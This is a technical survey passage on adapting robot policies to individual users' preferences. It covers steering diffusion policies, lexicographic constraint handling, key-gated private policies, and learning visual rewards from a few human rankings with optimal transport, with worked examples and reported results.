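DSRL can reduce the number of robot trials it needs by using two learned value estimates, or critics. The first uses the robot's experience to estimate how good each chunk is. To train the second, the program feeds many random noise values through the base policy and records the first critic's estimate for each resulting chunk. The second critic learns from these estimates which noise produces good chunks, without the robot having to move again. DSRL still needs a reward and a series of trials before it helps, whereas selection and guidance work as soon as someone has a score. Once trained, it needs only one sample per decision. The noise network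 can still forget an earlier user's task while learning a new one, although the base policy can't.

All three methods mostly bring out behaviours the policy can already produce. Selection only chooses among sampled chunks. DSRL can make a rare behaviour common, but it cannot produce one that no noise value generates. Guidance can go somewhat further, since the gradient may push a chunk to where the policy would not have put it. The push is local, so it can widen a detour around the stove but will not teach the arm to open a jar.

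### Keeping a preference below a hard requirement

A robot usually has to satisfy a user's preferences alongside other requirements. The owner of a house may want a delivery robot to stay off the lawn, and the robot must also avoid kerbs that it cannot climb. The usual approach is to add a weighted penalty for each, which determines how much lawn the robot will cross to avoid a kerb. Suppose the penalty is 10 points for an impassable kerb and one point for each metre of lawn. The robot will cross five metres of grass to avoid the kerb, as it should, but if the detour crosses 30 metres of grass, it will drive at the kerb and get stuck. A larger weight on kerbs would fix this route but might fail on one with more grass.

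Jia and How put the objectives in a strict order instead, so that no gain in a lower one can pay for a loss in a higher one. Such an order is called lexicographic, after the way dictionaries sort words by the first letter before considering the second. Let g be the cost of the hard requirement and f the cost of the preference. Reducing f alone would mean moving against its gradient, ∇f. Their method moves against a corrected direction:

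d = ∇f + λ∇g

λ = max((φ − ∇f·∇g) / ‖∇g‖², 0)

φ = min(αg, β‖∇g‖²)

The quantity φ is the rate at which the hard cost must fall. It is larger when the current violation g is large, but the second term caps it where the gradient is too weak for fast progress. If following the preference already reduces g fast enough, λ is zero and adds no correction. Otherwise, λ adds the smallest correction that meets the required rate.

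With ∇f = (1, 0), ∇g = (−1, 1), g = 0.5 and α = β = 1, following the preference alone would raise the hard cost at a rate of 1. The method computes φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.75, which gives d = (0.25, 0.75). The hard cost then falls at a rate of 0.5, and the preference cost falls at a quarter of its original rate.

After correcting every candidate in this way, the program chooses one by elimination. It keeps the candidates whose hard cost is within a small tolerance of the lowest, narrows these to the ones with nearly the lowest preference cost, and then narrows those to the ones that make the most progress towards the goal.

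The delivery benchmark consists of 60 simulated trips between front doors 9 to 66 metres apart. Jia and How chose trips on which the two objectives would matter. Of the straight-line routes, 55 crossed a lawn and 43 met a step of at least 10 cm, about the most the robot could safely climb. Every trip also had a passable route on pavement. The base policy was NavDP, a diffusion policy for navigation that proposed 16 paths at a time. The table gives averages over three runs of the 60 trips, with a range for the three best weight settings found.

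| | Unsteered | Selection only | Weighted sum | Lexicographic steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips completed | 44.3 | 48.0 | 49.7–51.0 | 56.0 |
| Trips with no lawn crossed | 17.3 | 23.3 | 22.3–23.0 | 49.3 |
| Lawn crossed per trip | 9.24 m | 7.01 m | 6.34–6.84 m | 2.60 m |
| Trips that failed at a high step | 12.0 | 9.0 | 5.7–8.3 | 2.0 |
| Distance driven per trip | 27.2 m | 27.2 m | 27.4–27.7 m | 36.9 m |

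Selection alone helped a little, but the robot drove no further than before, because none of the 16 candidates contained a proper detour. Most of the improvement came from the gradient. Trips became 36% longer on average, which a customer waiting for a meal might not accept.

The ordering makes less difference when the costs stay on a similar scale from one task to the next. On eight simulated LIBERO tasks, where an arm had to carry objects without passing close to others, lexicographic steering raised π0's success rate from 72% to 81% and cut the distance travelled inside the forbidden zone from 41 to 36 cm. A well-tuned weighted sum did equally well. In another test, where an arm moved a rod between obstacles, both methods reached 100% success, but the weighted sum did so at only one of the weights tried, while the lexicographic method did so at every setting of α from 0.1 to 1,000. Avoiding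 the search for a weight is probably the main benefit for a robot that meets a new preference every week.

The term "hard requirement" still overstates what the mathematics guarantees. The correction keeps the hard cost from rising only when steps are small, and only as accurately as the sensors measure that cost. The method also doesn't plan far ahead. On three of the 180 steered trips, the robot followed both objectives into a dead end and could not climb back onto the pavement. A household that needs a guarantee, such as that the arm never enters a cot, should enforce it with a separate safety controller.

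### Changing the structure of the task

Some preferences concern the order of steps or where things go, and adjusting one second of motion cannot satisfy them. Pan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure*, developed a method called ReStruct for such cases. It requires a policy made up of a state machine, whose states are phases of the task such as reaching and grasping, and a controller that produces the motion. Both come from demonstrations. Each link between two phases also stores examples of the actions demonstrators used to move from one to the other.

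The user types a preference, for example "pick the red cube first". A vision-language model translates it into a formula of temporal logic, a notation for stating what must happen eventually, always or next. If the state machine has only a general "pick" event, the model first splits it into picking red and picking blue. Software then converts the formula into a second state machine that accepts only sequences that satisfy the preference, and combines the two machines so that only steps allowed by both remain.

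A valid plan can still be physically impossible. For example, demonstrators may grip a can from above to drop it into a bin, but the same grip leaves no clearance under a shelf. ReStruct therefore replays recorded demonstrations through the combined machine, discards those that break the new rules, and keeps only the stored actions from the rest. The controller, whose weights stay fixed, blends these actions according to what the camera shows and adds a learned correction. In a simulated stacking task, the robot succeeded in the preferred way in 98.4% of trials with the replay and 14.1% without it.

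Across five preferences in simulation, ReStruct averaged 70.9%, compared with 34% for π0.5 with the preference in its prompt. When asked to pass a teapot in a particular way using a real arm, π0.5 completed the task in 81.2% of 32 trials but followed the preference in only 18.8%, while ReStruct did both every time. The gap may be smaller today because π0.5's successor, π0.7, follows unusual instructions much better.

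ReStruct requires a policy in state-machine form, so a developer who already has a VLA must convert it first, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that conversion reduces performance. The method can recombine demonstrated behaviours but not invent new ones. If a sentence is translated into the wrong formula, the robot will follow the wrong rule, but somebody can check the formula before the robot moves.

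### Finding the user's own cup

The preferences discussed so far concern how the robot acts, but an instruction such as "bring my cup" also depends on which object the user means. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (Lee, Mo and Han, 2026) handles such instructions by editing the policy's inputs instead of its outputs.

The user takes about five photographs of the cup. When the task begins, an object detector finds everything in the camera image that looks like a cup. An image encoder converts each candidate and each photograph into a list of numbers, which the software uses to match each photograph to the most similar candidate. It selects the candidate matched by the most photographs. Another program traces that candidate's outline, colours it with a semi-transparent tint, and tracks it as it moves. The software then changes "my cup"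 in the instruction to "the red cup", which the frozen policy can already follow. A household with other red cups would presumably need a different tint.

The whole process adds a quarter of a second at the start and 0.02 seconds per decision, compared with 0.20 seconds for the policy itself.

Lee and colleagues compared the method with the unmodified policy and two alternatives. One added a written description of the object to the instruction, and the other used the photographs to learn a new "word" for the object by optimising an input to the language encoder. In each trial, the target was among similar objects of the same category.

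| Success rate | Unmodified policy | Written description | Learned word | Visual Attentive Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting an object, simulation (average of five tasks) | 34% | 45% | 46% | 62% |
| Picking up a pen holder, simulation | 8.5% | 9% | 24% | 60.3% |
| Putting a shaver, simulation: picking it up | 0% | 0% | 8.3% | 71.3% |

On a real robot arm with eight kinds of household object, the method selected the right object in 80% of trials, compared with 30% for the unmodified policy and 40% to 45% for the alternatives. When the robot also had to pick up the object and put it somewhere, its success rate was 58.8%, compared with 18.8% for the unmodified policy and about 30% for the alternatives.

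The real selection trials offered three objects, so the unmodified policy's 30% is about what guessing would achieve, and the word "my" did not help it choose. The learned word did little better, even though it let the underlying language model recognise the object in more than 95% of test questions. Recognising an object when asked about it is evidently not enough to make the policy reach for it.

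About half of the failures on the real arm occurred because the software tinted different objects in different camera views, so the policy received contradictory instructions. In most of the others, the software marked the right object but the policy executed the movement badly. Better matching between cameras should fix the first problem, but the second needs a better base policy. The method also can't distinguish objects that look the same, such as two identical white mugs that belong to different people. Nor can it handle "put it in my usual place", since Lee and colleagues leave preferences about locations to future work.

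### Policies that accept a description of the user

A developer can also train the policy once, in advance, with an extra input that describes the user. The developer can then adapt the robot to each user by changing the few numbers in that input.

Yang, Wu and Jing (2026), in *MO-VLA*, used weights for competing objectives. Their policy receives a list w of non-negative numbers that add up to 1, such as 0.3 for efficiency and 0.7 for safety. A small network turns w into a scale δ and a shift β for each internal feature h of the action head, the part of the policy that outputs commands:

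h′ = δ(w) · h + β(w)

Training starts with ordinary behavioural cloning. The researchers then freeze the vision-language backbone and set δ to about 1 and β to about 0, so the new input initially changes nothing. In each practice episode, the program draws a random w, and reinforcement learning adjusts the action head to maximise the weighted sum of the two rewards. A penalty for departing from the cloned policy, which weakens as training proceeds, keeps the robot from losing its skills. When Yang and colleagues removed the penalty, success rates fluctuated wildly.

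At run time, a language model splits "open the drawer carefully" into a plain instruction and a pair of weights. In a simulated drawer-opening task, the policy's behaviour shifted smoothly between the two objectives as the wording changed from "rapidly" to "precisely". At each extreme, it nearly matched a separate policy trained for that objective alone. Across eight tasks, it succeeded 90% of the time on average, compared with 64% after cloning and 88% for a similar model trained only to succeed.

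Users do not have to label any data, but the robot needs 300,000 steps of practice with a reward for each objective. That is feasible in a simulator, and Yang and colleagues did not try a real robot. In their experiments, "safety" meant small, smooth movements, with no people nearby. A user who mainly cares about noise, or about the distance between the arm and their face, has no number to adjust for that preference.

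Even a user who cares only about the listed objectives may not get the compromise they want. Suppose the robot could learn three behaviours, scoring (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on efficiency and safety. For any weights that add up to 1, at least one of the first two has a weighted sum of 0.5 or more, while the third has 0.4. The third therefore never maximises the sum, even though a user who finds both extremes unacceptable would prefer it.

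Hand-written rewards are awkward for qualities like gentleness. *TacStyle* takes its measure of style from demonstrations instead. Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues (2026), in *TacStyle*, trained an encoder that compresses a whole demonstration into a single number z, and a policy that receives z along with its usual inputs. To reproduce both firm and gentle demonstrations, the policy needs z to indicate which kind it is imitating. A second training term spaces the numbers evenly:

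(|zᵢ − zⱼ| − β · d(i, j))²

Here d(i, j) is the average distance between demonstrations i and j at matching moments, and β is a learned scale. If one wipe differs from the gentlest wipe twice as much as another does, its z should be twice as far from the gentlest wipe's z. A language model can then choose z using labels for only the two ends of the range. If 0 means "wipe softly" and 1 means "wipe firmly", it chooses about 0.5 for "moderate". After a wipe at 0.8, "slightly softer" lowers z by 10% to 20% of the range, to between 0.6 and 0.7.

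Robledo and colleagues used 30 demonstrations of simulated table-wiping at five heights, and 15 of a real arm helping a person fold a T-shirt at three degrees of tightness. TacStyle came closer to the requested style than policies that took the words directly, unless those policies had labels for every style in the data. When repeatedly asked to fold "a bit more loosely than before", only TacStyle made the fold looser each time, while the other policies quickly settled on one tightness.

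A language model wrote the prompts, rather than people, and the real folding policy used touch and joint positions without a camera. The distance d also measures every difference between two demonstrations, including those unrelated to style. If the shirts had lain in different places on the table, z might have come to represent their position. The language model must choose a value between the gentlest and firmest demonstrations, so someone who wants a softer touch than any demonstrator used will get the softest available. Combining several qualities, as in "firmly but slowly", remains untested.

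Some habits, such as exactly how a person brakes, merges and overtakes, are hard to express in either weights or words. A policy can instead learn a list of numbers for each person, called a user embedding, from recordings of their driving, and use it as an input when planning. The person can then give spoken instructions for immediate needs, such as hurrying to catch a train. A driving policy trained this way on data from several real drivers adapted better to instructions about style in simulation. In user studies, people could recognise its driving as a particular driver's style.

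An embedding requires more from the user than a sentence does, because the user must provide recordings of their own behaviour. These are easy to collect in a car, which its owner drives anyway, but much harder to collect with a robot arm that its owner has never controlled. A user who drives unlike anyone in the training data is also a problem, because the policy has not learned how to respond to their embedding and may well treat them as the most similar driver in that data.

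### A few policies for many people

A company with thousands of customers may not want a separate policy for each one. In the United States, powered exoskeletons for medical use need software validation and clinical evaluation, and nobody could repeat that for every wearer. A single policy for everyone is easier to check, but it averages over users with conflicting preferences. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise called PREC, which groups users with similar preferences, learns one reward model per group, and trains one policy for each group.

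The method first pools everyone's recorded motions, without their labels, and trains an encoder to predict how each action will change the robot's state. This gives all the reward models a common description of motion that does not depend on anyone's noisy judgements. Each group k then has its own small network that scores motions. Given a user's marks of good and bad, the program calculates how well each group's network explains them:

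Lₖ = product over the user's labels of P(label | network k)

Suppose network A gives a user's three marks probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and network B gives them 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4. The products are 0.504 and 0.12, so if the groups start out equally likely, the probability that the user belongs to group A is 0.504 / (0.504 + 0.12), or about 81%.

The program assigns every user to the best-fitting group, retrains each group's network on its members' labels, and repeats both steps eight times. Labels from users outside the group are also included in the training, at 5% of the weight of a member's labels. Without them, the network of a group that briefly shrank to two or three people would overfit to their quirks, and the program would then assign the wrong users to that group in the next round.

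Kim and colleagues tested PREC with 30 scripted users who judged the gaits of simulated walking robots by three qualities, such as stability and energy use. Each user labelled 50 or 100 short clips, depending on the robot. With three or five groups, PREC satisfied users better than one shared policy or 30 individual ones, both on average and among the least satisfied 30%. The pattern largely held when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels.

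PREC's advantage depends on each user giving few labels. On one of the robots, it was well ahead when users gave 10 to 50 labels each, but at 500 labels the individual policies achieved the highest average satisfaction. Few people would label 500 clips, so grouping users looks like the better choice for most products.

But some users still fared badly. On the four-legged robot, satisfaction averaged 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 0.17 among the worst-off 30%. A user with rare preferences gets the policy of the nearest group, and adding groups makes each one harder to train and check. The scripted users all weighed the same three qualities, whereas real people may care about entirely different things. The experiments used no camera images, so grouping the users of a visuomotor policy would also require an encoder that picks out what they care about in a scene.

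A new user would need only enough labels to identify the right group, rather than a new policy. Choosing among five groups takes at most 2.3 bits of information, so a few well-chosen questions might be enough if the user resembles one of the groups. Kim and colleagues evaluated only the users whose labels they had trained on, so this remains to be tested.

### Keeping preferences private

A personalised policy contains information about its owner, because anyone who has a copy can run it and watch what the robot cooks, how it handles medication or how slowly it moves around a frail person. In *Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy*, Christie, Parekh and Losey (2025) designed PRoP so that the robot shows this behaviour only when given a key, such as a password.

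A small network converts the bits of the key into a list of multipliers δ, which change one of the policy's internal layers:

z′ = f(W · diag(δ) · z + b)

Here z is the layer's input, W and b are its weights and biases, f is its activation function, and diag(δ) multiplies each element of z by its multiplier in δ. Without a key, the layer works as it did originally.

Training teaches the policy to reproduce the user's preferred behaviour when given the right key, and to behave like the original policy when given no key, a random key, or a key that differs only slightly from the right one. The slightly wrong keys matter because neural networks tend to respond similarly to similar inputs, so an almost correct key could otherwise produce most of the preferred behaviour.

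Unlike the other methods here, PRoP changes the policy's weights. All users share one network, but each new user requires another round of training, which needs the original training objective to preserve the default behaviour.

In simulated reaching and image-labelling tasks, PRoP distinguished right keys from wrong ones better than two alternatives, including a network that took the key as another input. A single network could serve about 16 users with different labelling rules before its performance began to fall, which would be enough for a family but not for a hospital.

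In a user study, 12 people ordered sandwiches from a robot arm. For each method, the arm assembled one sandwich with the participant's key, one with a random key and one with a key that was wrong by a single bit. PRoP had the best average scores for both fulfilling orders and keeping them secret. With so few participants, its advantage in secrecy was statistically significant over only one of the two alternatives, and its advantage in fulfilling orders was not significant over both.

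The protection covers the finished policy, not its training data. A developer who trains the policy on the user's demonstrations has already seen the preferences, and probably the key as well. To keep them from the developer, the policy would have to be trained in the user's home or on a computer that the developer cannot inspect.

PRoP also has no proof of secrecy comparable to that of encryption. Christie and colleagues rejected encryption because it could make the network up to ten million times slower. Someone with a copy of the policy and its key network can try passwords until the behaviour changes. At a thousandth of a second per attempt, trying the million most common passwords would take about 17 minutes. A long random key would stop this attack, but not necessarily one that analyses the weights directly.

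## Learning a visual reward from a few comparisons

Several steering methods, and most ways of fine-tuning, need a score for the robot's behaviour. A developer can write the score by hand when software already has the position of the cup's handle. When the only record of a rollout is video, a program has to learn the score from images. But 20 or 30 comparisons from one user contain far too little information to train an image network from scratch. Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL) therefore uses the comparisons only to adjust the encoder that condenses each image into a list of numbers. A fixed formula then scores a rollout by how closely its frames match those of a video the user likes.

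*What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced RAPL and tested it in simulation. Tian and colleagues applied it to a real robot arm a year later.

### What a ranking teaches the encoder

The user watches three videos and ranks them. Call the best one i, the middle one j and the worst one k. RAPL treats the ranking as a statement about similarity: in the ways that matter to this user, j is more like i than k is. If d is a distance between two encoded videos, the Bradley-Terry model gives

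P(j is closer to i than k is) = exp(−d(i, j)) / (exp(−d(i, j)) + exp(−d(i, k)))

Training adjusts the encoder to make this probability high for all the user's rankings. Suppose the two better videos show the robot grasping the bag by its edge at opposite ends of the table, while the worst shows it squeezing the bag at the same place on the table as in the best. An ordinary encoder may place the best and worst videos close together because most of their pixels match. To fit the ranking, training has to make the encoder less sensitive to where the bag is and more sensitive to where the gripper is on the bag. Tian and colleagues call this representation alignment, because the encoder should end up treating videos as similar when the user does.

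Training treats the middle-ranked video as more similar to the best one than the worst video is, but this assumption can be wrong. If the middle video shows the arm knocking over a glass and the worst shows it crushing the chips, neither has much in common with the best video, yet training will still pull the glass video towards it.

### Matching the frames of two videos

The distance d has to compare videos without being told which moments correspond. RAPL uses optimal transport, which treats each video as a set of equal weights, one per frame, and finds the cheapest way to move one set onto the other:

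d(i, j) = min over μ of Σ c(t, t′) · μ(t, t′)

Here c(t, t′) is the cost of matching frame t of one video with frame t′ of the other, for example the cosine distance between their encodings, and μ(t, t′) is the weight that moves between them. With T frames in each video, every frame sends or receives a total weight of 1/T. (Tian and colleagues' printed formula has an extra minus sign, which would make the probability above favour the less similar video.)

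Optimal transport works well here because two videos almost never share an identical frame. Some other measures, including the KL divergence, become useless when two distributions don't overlap. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the transport distance remains informative even when the distributions barely overlap.

Take two videos of two frames each. Matching first with first costs 0.1 and second with second costs 0.2, while the crosswise matches cost 0.9 and 0.8. Each frame has a weight of 0.5, so matching in order costs 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15, and matching crosswise costs 0.85. The distance is the smaller number, 0.15. If a disliked video lies at a distance of 0.6 from the same anchor, the model gives the user's ranking a probability of

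exp(−0.15) / (exp(−0.15) + exp(−0.6)) ≈ 0.61

If training then moves the two distances to 0.05 and 1.2, the probability rises to 0.76.

Finding the exact optimum takes too long for real videos, so RAPL uses the Sinkhorn algorithm. It quickly solves a slightly altered problem, but it spreads each frame's weight over several frames in the other video.

### From distance to reward

After training, the encoder stays fixed. The reward for frame t of a new rollout is its share of the cost of matching a preferred video, with the sign reversed:

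r(t) = −Σ c(t, t′) · μ*(t, t′)

The sum runs over the frames t′ of the preferred video, and μ* is the plan with the lowest total cost. In the example, the two frames receive rewards of −0.05 and −0.10. If the second frame had shown a squeeze and had a matching cost of 0.8, its reward would have been −0.40. Rewarding every frame helps reinforcement learning because it indicates which moment went wrong, which a single judgment of the whole rollout does not.

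When several preferred videos are available, the program compares the rollout with the one it matches most closely. A rollout in which the arm holds the left edge is then not penalized for differing from another preferred video that shows the arm holding the right edge.

### Results in simulation

In the simulations, a formula stood in for the user. The main task was to push two objects to a goal area with a Franka arm. The formula gave higher scores when the objects were near the goal and near each other, to represent a user who wants things pushed together instead of one at a time. RAPL learned its reward from the formula's rankings of 150 triplets of videos. Reinforcement learning with this reward reached a success rate of about 70%, close to the rate with the formula itself as the reward. Most of the alternatives reached at most about 10%.

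Five of those alternatives used the same transport reward with other encoders, so the transport formula and the preferred videos are not enough without an encoder adjusted using the user's rankings. Among these encoders, MVP had learned to fill in missing parts of images. TCC had learned to track how far a task has progressed, and the reward computed with it favored pushing a single object towards the goal.

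The remaining alternative was a direct reward model, trained on the same 150 triplets to score images. It started from the same image network as RAPL, and both methods adjusted only the last layer. Heat maps showed that the direct model's output depended heavily on the robot arm and the background, while RAPL's depended on the objects, the point of contact and the goal area. Doubling the direct model's labels to 300 helped only a little. The comparison somewhat favors RAPL, because its reward also used ten preferred demonstrations.

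RAPL's advantage also depended on how complicated the images were. In a much simpler two-dimensional world, the direct reward model was a serious competitor.

Fewer labels reduced success gradually:

| Triplets | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 150 | about 70% |
| 100 | about 65% |
| 50 | about 58% |
| 25 | about 45% |

Most of the improvement came from the first 25 triplets. Even with all 150, the learned reward only roughly matched the formula. Across 100 videos, its average rank correlation with the formula was 0.59, compared with 0.38 for the direct model and between −0.10 and 0.19 for the transport rewards with unaligned encoders that Tian and colleagues measured.

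The encoder, trained on videos of the Franka arm, also worked on a different robot. A Kuka arm trained with the resulting reward learned to push objects together about as well as one trained with the true formula, although the rank correlation fell to 0.47. Users who replace their robot might therefore not have to label everything again.

These experiments were easier than learning in a real home in two ways. The preferences came from a formula that gives every video a definite score, and the researchers chose videos with scores spread evenly from bad to good. A base policy that rarely does what the user wants would supply mostly bad videos. The policies also received the true positions of the objects instead of camera images. This isolates the quality of the reward, which did come from images, but it means the researchers trained no visuomotor policies in simulation.

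### Three tasks on a real arm

In the hardware study, Tian and colleagues trained a camera-driven diffusion policy for each task on 100 demonstrations that included several ways of doing it. The user wanted the arm to lift a cup by the handle without touching the inside, to pick up a fork by the handle and lay it gently in a bowl, and to hold a bag of chips by its edges. For each task, the researchers used RAPL to expand the user's 20 rankings of the policy's rollouts into 200 synthetic ones, then fine-tuned the policy on those with DPO.

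The scores below are the share of 15 random arrangements in which the user approved of what the robot did.

| Source of the rankings for fine-tuning | Human rankings | Cup | Fork | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Labelled by hand | 100 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| RAPL | 20 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Direct reward model | 20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Direct reward model | 60 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
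| Transport with TCC encoder | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Transport with R3M encoder | 0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Transport with MVP encoder | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Averaged over the tasks, RAPL and hand-labelling both scored 0.67, compared with 0.27 for the base policy. Each arrangement accounts for about 0.07 of a task's score, so RAPL's lead over hand-labelling on the cup and the chips could be due to only one or two runs, and confidence intervals for scores from so few trials are wide. The improvement on the cup, from 0.2 to 0.8, is much harder to attribute to chance. The fork task had the weakest result, perhaps because that preference had two parts, the grip and the height of the drop.

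Tian and colleagues say that RAPL needs five times less human preference data, based on comparing its 20 rankings with the 100 hand-labelled ones. They chose both numbers and did not report how a policy would perform after training directly on 20 or 50 hand-labelled rankings. If 50 had been enough, the reduction would be two and a half times. The comparison with the direct reward model is more informative, since that model averaged 0.27 with the same 20 rankings and 0.50 with three times as many.

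### How the reward goes wrong

With only 20 rankings, the encoder may learn an accidental pattern, such as whether the bag lies near the window. A developer can easily test for this by recording the same edge grasp in two places and under two kinds of light. If the encoder places those videos further apart than videos of an edge grasp and a squeeze in the same place, it is responding more to the location or lighting than to the type of grasp.

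The reward also needs a preferred video for comparison, so if the base policy never holds the bag by its edges, somebody has to demonstrate that grasp. Good behaviour that looks unlike every example will score badly too. A user who would accept the arm lifting the bag from underneath can express this only if a video of that grasp is among the rankings or the examples.

Synthetic rankings then multiply any errors in the reward. If the reward orders 85% of pairs correctly, about 30 of 200 synthetic rankings will be wrong. The policy could learn to ignore these mistakes if they were random, but a reward that favours bags near the window makes the same mistake every time. Such errors can leave the policy further from the user's wishes than it was before fine-tuning. In the hardware experiments, fine-tuning on rankings from the R3M encoder lowered the chips score from 0.4 to 0.1.

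Automatic labelling can go wrong even when it starts from real human judgements. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested SURF, a method in which a reward model trained on a few labels produces more labels for its own training. On one simulated hopping robot, the normalised score fell from 36.5 with the human labels alone to 9.3 with SURF's labels added. The researchers attribute the drop to confirmation bias, in which the early model's mistakes become training data for the later one.

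### Speed and order

Optimal transport ignores the order of the frames, so a video of the fork going into the bowl has a distance of zero from the same video played backwards. *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* (2024) describes this as treating the video as a bag of frames. The paper also notes that the reward for a frame depends on the whole rollout, because the optimal transport plan changes when other frames change. The same grasp can therefore earn different rewards in two rollouts, which makes reinforcement learning less stable.

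Speed is a problem for the same reason. If the arm does everything at half speed, each part of the motion still takes up the same share of the video, so the transport cost barely changes. RAPL's encoder processes one image at a time, so it can't detect speed either. The method could learn that a user wants the arm to linger before it touches the cup, but not that they want the whole job done faster, because only lingering changes the mix of frames.

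*Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (2025) lists RAPL among the methods that depend on matching individual frames, and proposes ordered coverage alignment (ORCA) instead. ORCA treats each frame of the demonstration as a subgoal and estimates whether the robot has reached all of them in order. Let q(j, t) be the closeness of demonstration frame j to rollout frame t, on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot's coverage K of the first j subgoals by time t is then

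K(j, t) = max(q(j, t) · K(j − 1, t), K(j, t − 1))

The first term gives credit for reaching subgoal j after the earlier ones, and the second keeps any credit the robot already had. The score is the coverage of all subgoals except the final one, multiplied by the closeness of the current frame to the final subgoal. Suppose a demonstration has two frames, and closeness is 0.9 for matching frames and 0.1 for non-matching ones. A rollout that visits the two positions in order finishes with a score of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while one that visits them in reverse finishes with 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Optimal transport would score both rollouts equally.

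Progress-Guided Preference Generation (PGPG) uses ORCA to generate synthetic rankings without human labels. Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, score a segment of a rollout by how much its ORCA score rises from beginning to end. They compare the segment with several demonstrations and keep the best result. They then prefer whichever of two segments made more progress, and discard the pair if the two are nearly equal.

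They tested the rankings on five simulated tasks, starting from diffusion policies that succeeded about 40% of the time. Fine-tuning on PGPG's rankings raised average success to about 75%. Rankings from temporal optimal transport, a version of the transport reward that takes order into account, gave 42%, or 58% when Luu and colleagues also scored segments by their gain. These policies again received object positions instead of images. A smaller test used GR00T N1.7, a VLA that works from camera images, and raised its average success from 50.5% to 72.1% with five demonstrations and 20 rollouts for each of ten simulated tasks.

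PGPG also required a trade-off between the accuracy and the number of labels. Discarding more of the close pairs made the remaining labels more accurate, but performance peaked at a moderate threshold. The strictest threshold left too few labels to train a good policy, although almost all of them were correct.

These rankings teach the robot to finish the task. They would teach it to do so in the manner the user wants only if all the reference demonstrations shared that manner and the encoder could detect it. Luu and colleagues used the shortest demonstrations as references, and that choice introduces a preference of its own. The encoder results also suggest that the rankings teach completion rather than manner. R3M worked best of the three encoders Luu and colleagues tried, but in Tian and colleagues' study it made two of the three policies worse. R3M was trained partly on the order of frames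 in videos of everyday activity, which should help it recognise how far a task has progressed but gives it little information about whether this user minds a gripper inside the cup.

### Spreading a few labels over many videos

Another way to get more out of a handful of labels is to copy them to similar videos. Video-based Optimal Transport Preference (VOTP), the method that Luu and colleagues compared with SURF, uses optimal transport to match whole clips instead of frames. A frozen video encoder turns each clip into one list of numbers, and VOTP matches the labelled clips with the unlabelled ones so that the total difference between matched clips is as small as possible.

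Suppose the user prefers clip A to clip B, and the program wants a label for clips X and Y. The transport plan puts a weight of 0.4 on matching A with X and B with Y, and 0.1 on each of the other two matches. The evidence that X is better is

0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15

The largest possible value here is 0.25, so the score is 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1. With more labelled pairs, the program adds up the evidence from all of them and keeps only labels whose scores are far enough from zero.

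In tests on a real robot arm, a person labelled five pairs for lifting a banana and ten for opening a drawer, and VOTP then labelled 2,000 and 3,000 more, respectively. Over ten trials per task, the resulting policies, which used camera images, succeeded 80% of the time with the banana and 70% with the drawer, compared with 50% on both tasks with the human labels alone. In simulation, changes in lighting, textures and moving backgrounds made little difference, which suggests that the video encoder is already insensitive to much of what could distort a reward.

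A video encoder can also capture movement, so VOTP could in principle learn a preference about speed. But unlike RAPL, VOTP never adjusts the encoder to the user. If the encoder represents an edge grasp and a squeeze similarly, more labels will not separate them. VOTP's real-robot tests don't show how often this happens, because any user would count a banana left on the table as a failure.

### General-purpose reward models

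Since RAPL appeared, most of the effort on visual rewards has gone into models that score any robot on any task from a video and an instruction. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained one with eight billion parameters on about 45,000 scored episodes. It rates the final state of a rollout from 1 (no success) to 5 (every requirement met). To get enough examples of failure, they cut successful videos short or paired them with instructions the robot had not carried out. On 2,831 test episodes, the model's ratings were off by 0.67 points on average, the smallest error among 22 models. The others included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken.

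Lee and colleagues then used the ratings to train a real arm with DSRL, the method that learns which noise to start from.

| Success over 20 trials | Placing a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| Rewards from RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Rewards from a person | 75% | 90% |

Neither task was in the reward model's training data, and nobody had to label rollouts from either one. When the goal is competence, this saves more labeling than RAPL does. But the rating depends on the final state, and a bag of crushed chips looks much like a bag of whole ones, so the rating may miss the damage.

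Robometer, another general model, learns from comparisons, so its training is closer to preference learning. To train it, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) assembled over a million recordings from 21 types of robot and generated the comparisons automatically. The preferred video shows a success instead of a failure, the right task instead of a different one, or normal playback instead of a section running backwards. These rules give no preference between two successful demonstrations with different grasps. The model also receives exactly eight frames from each video, so that it cannot use length as a sign of quality. This is sensible for judging competence, but it removes most of the information that matters to a user who wants a faster robot.

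A general model can also be less effective than a few examples of the task at hand. When Luu and colleagues replaced PGPG's rankings with Robometer's and left the rest of the training unchanged, average success on the five simulated tasks fell from 75% to 45%. Robometer also took about 31 times as long to score each rollout.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey such models in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*. They say human labels can capture grasp stability, acceptable contact and unstated preferences, which are hard to infer from elapsed time or object positions alone. They also find current models too coarse to detect an unstable grasp or the early signs of a failed one.

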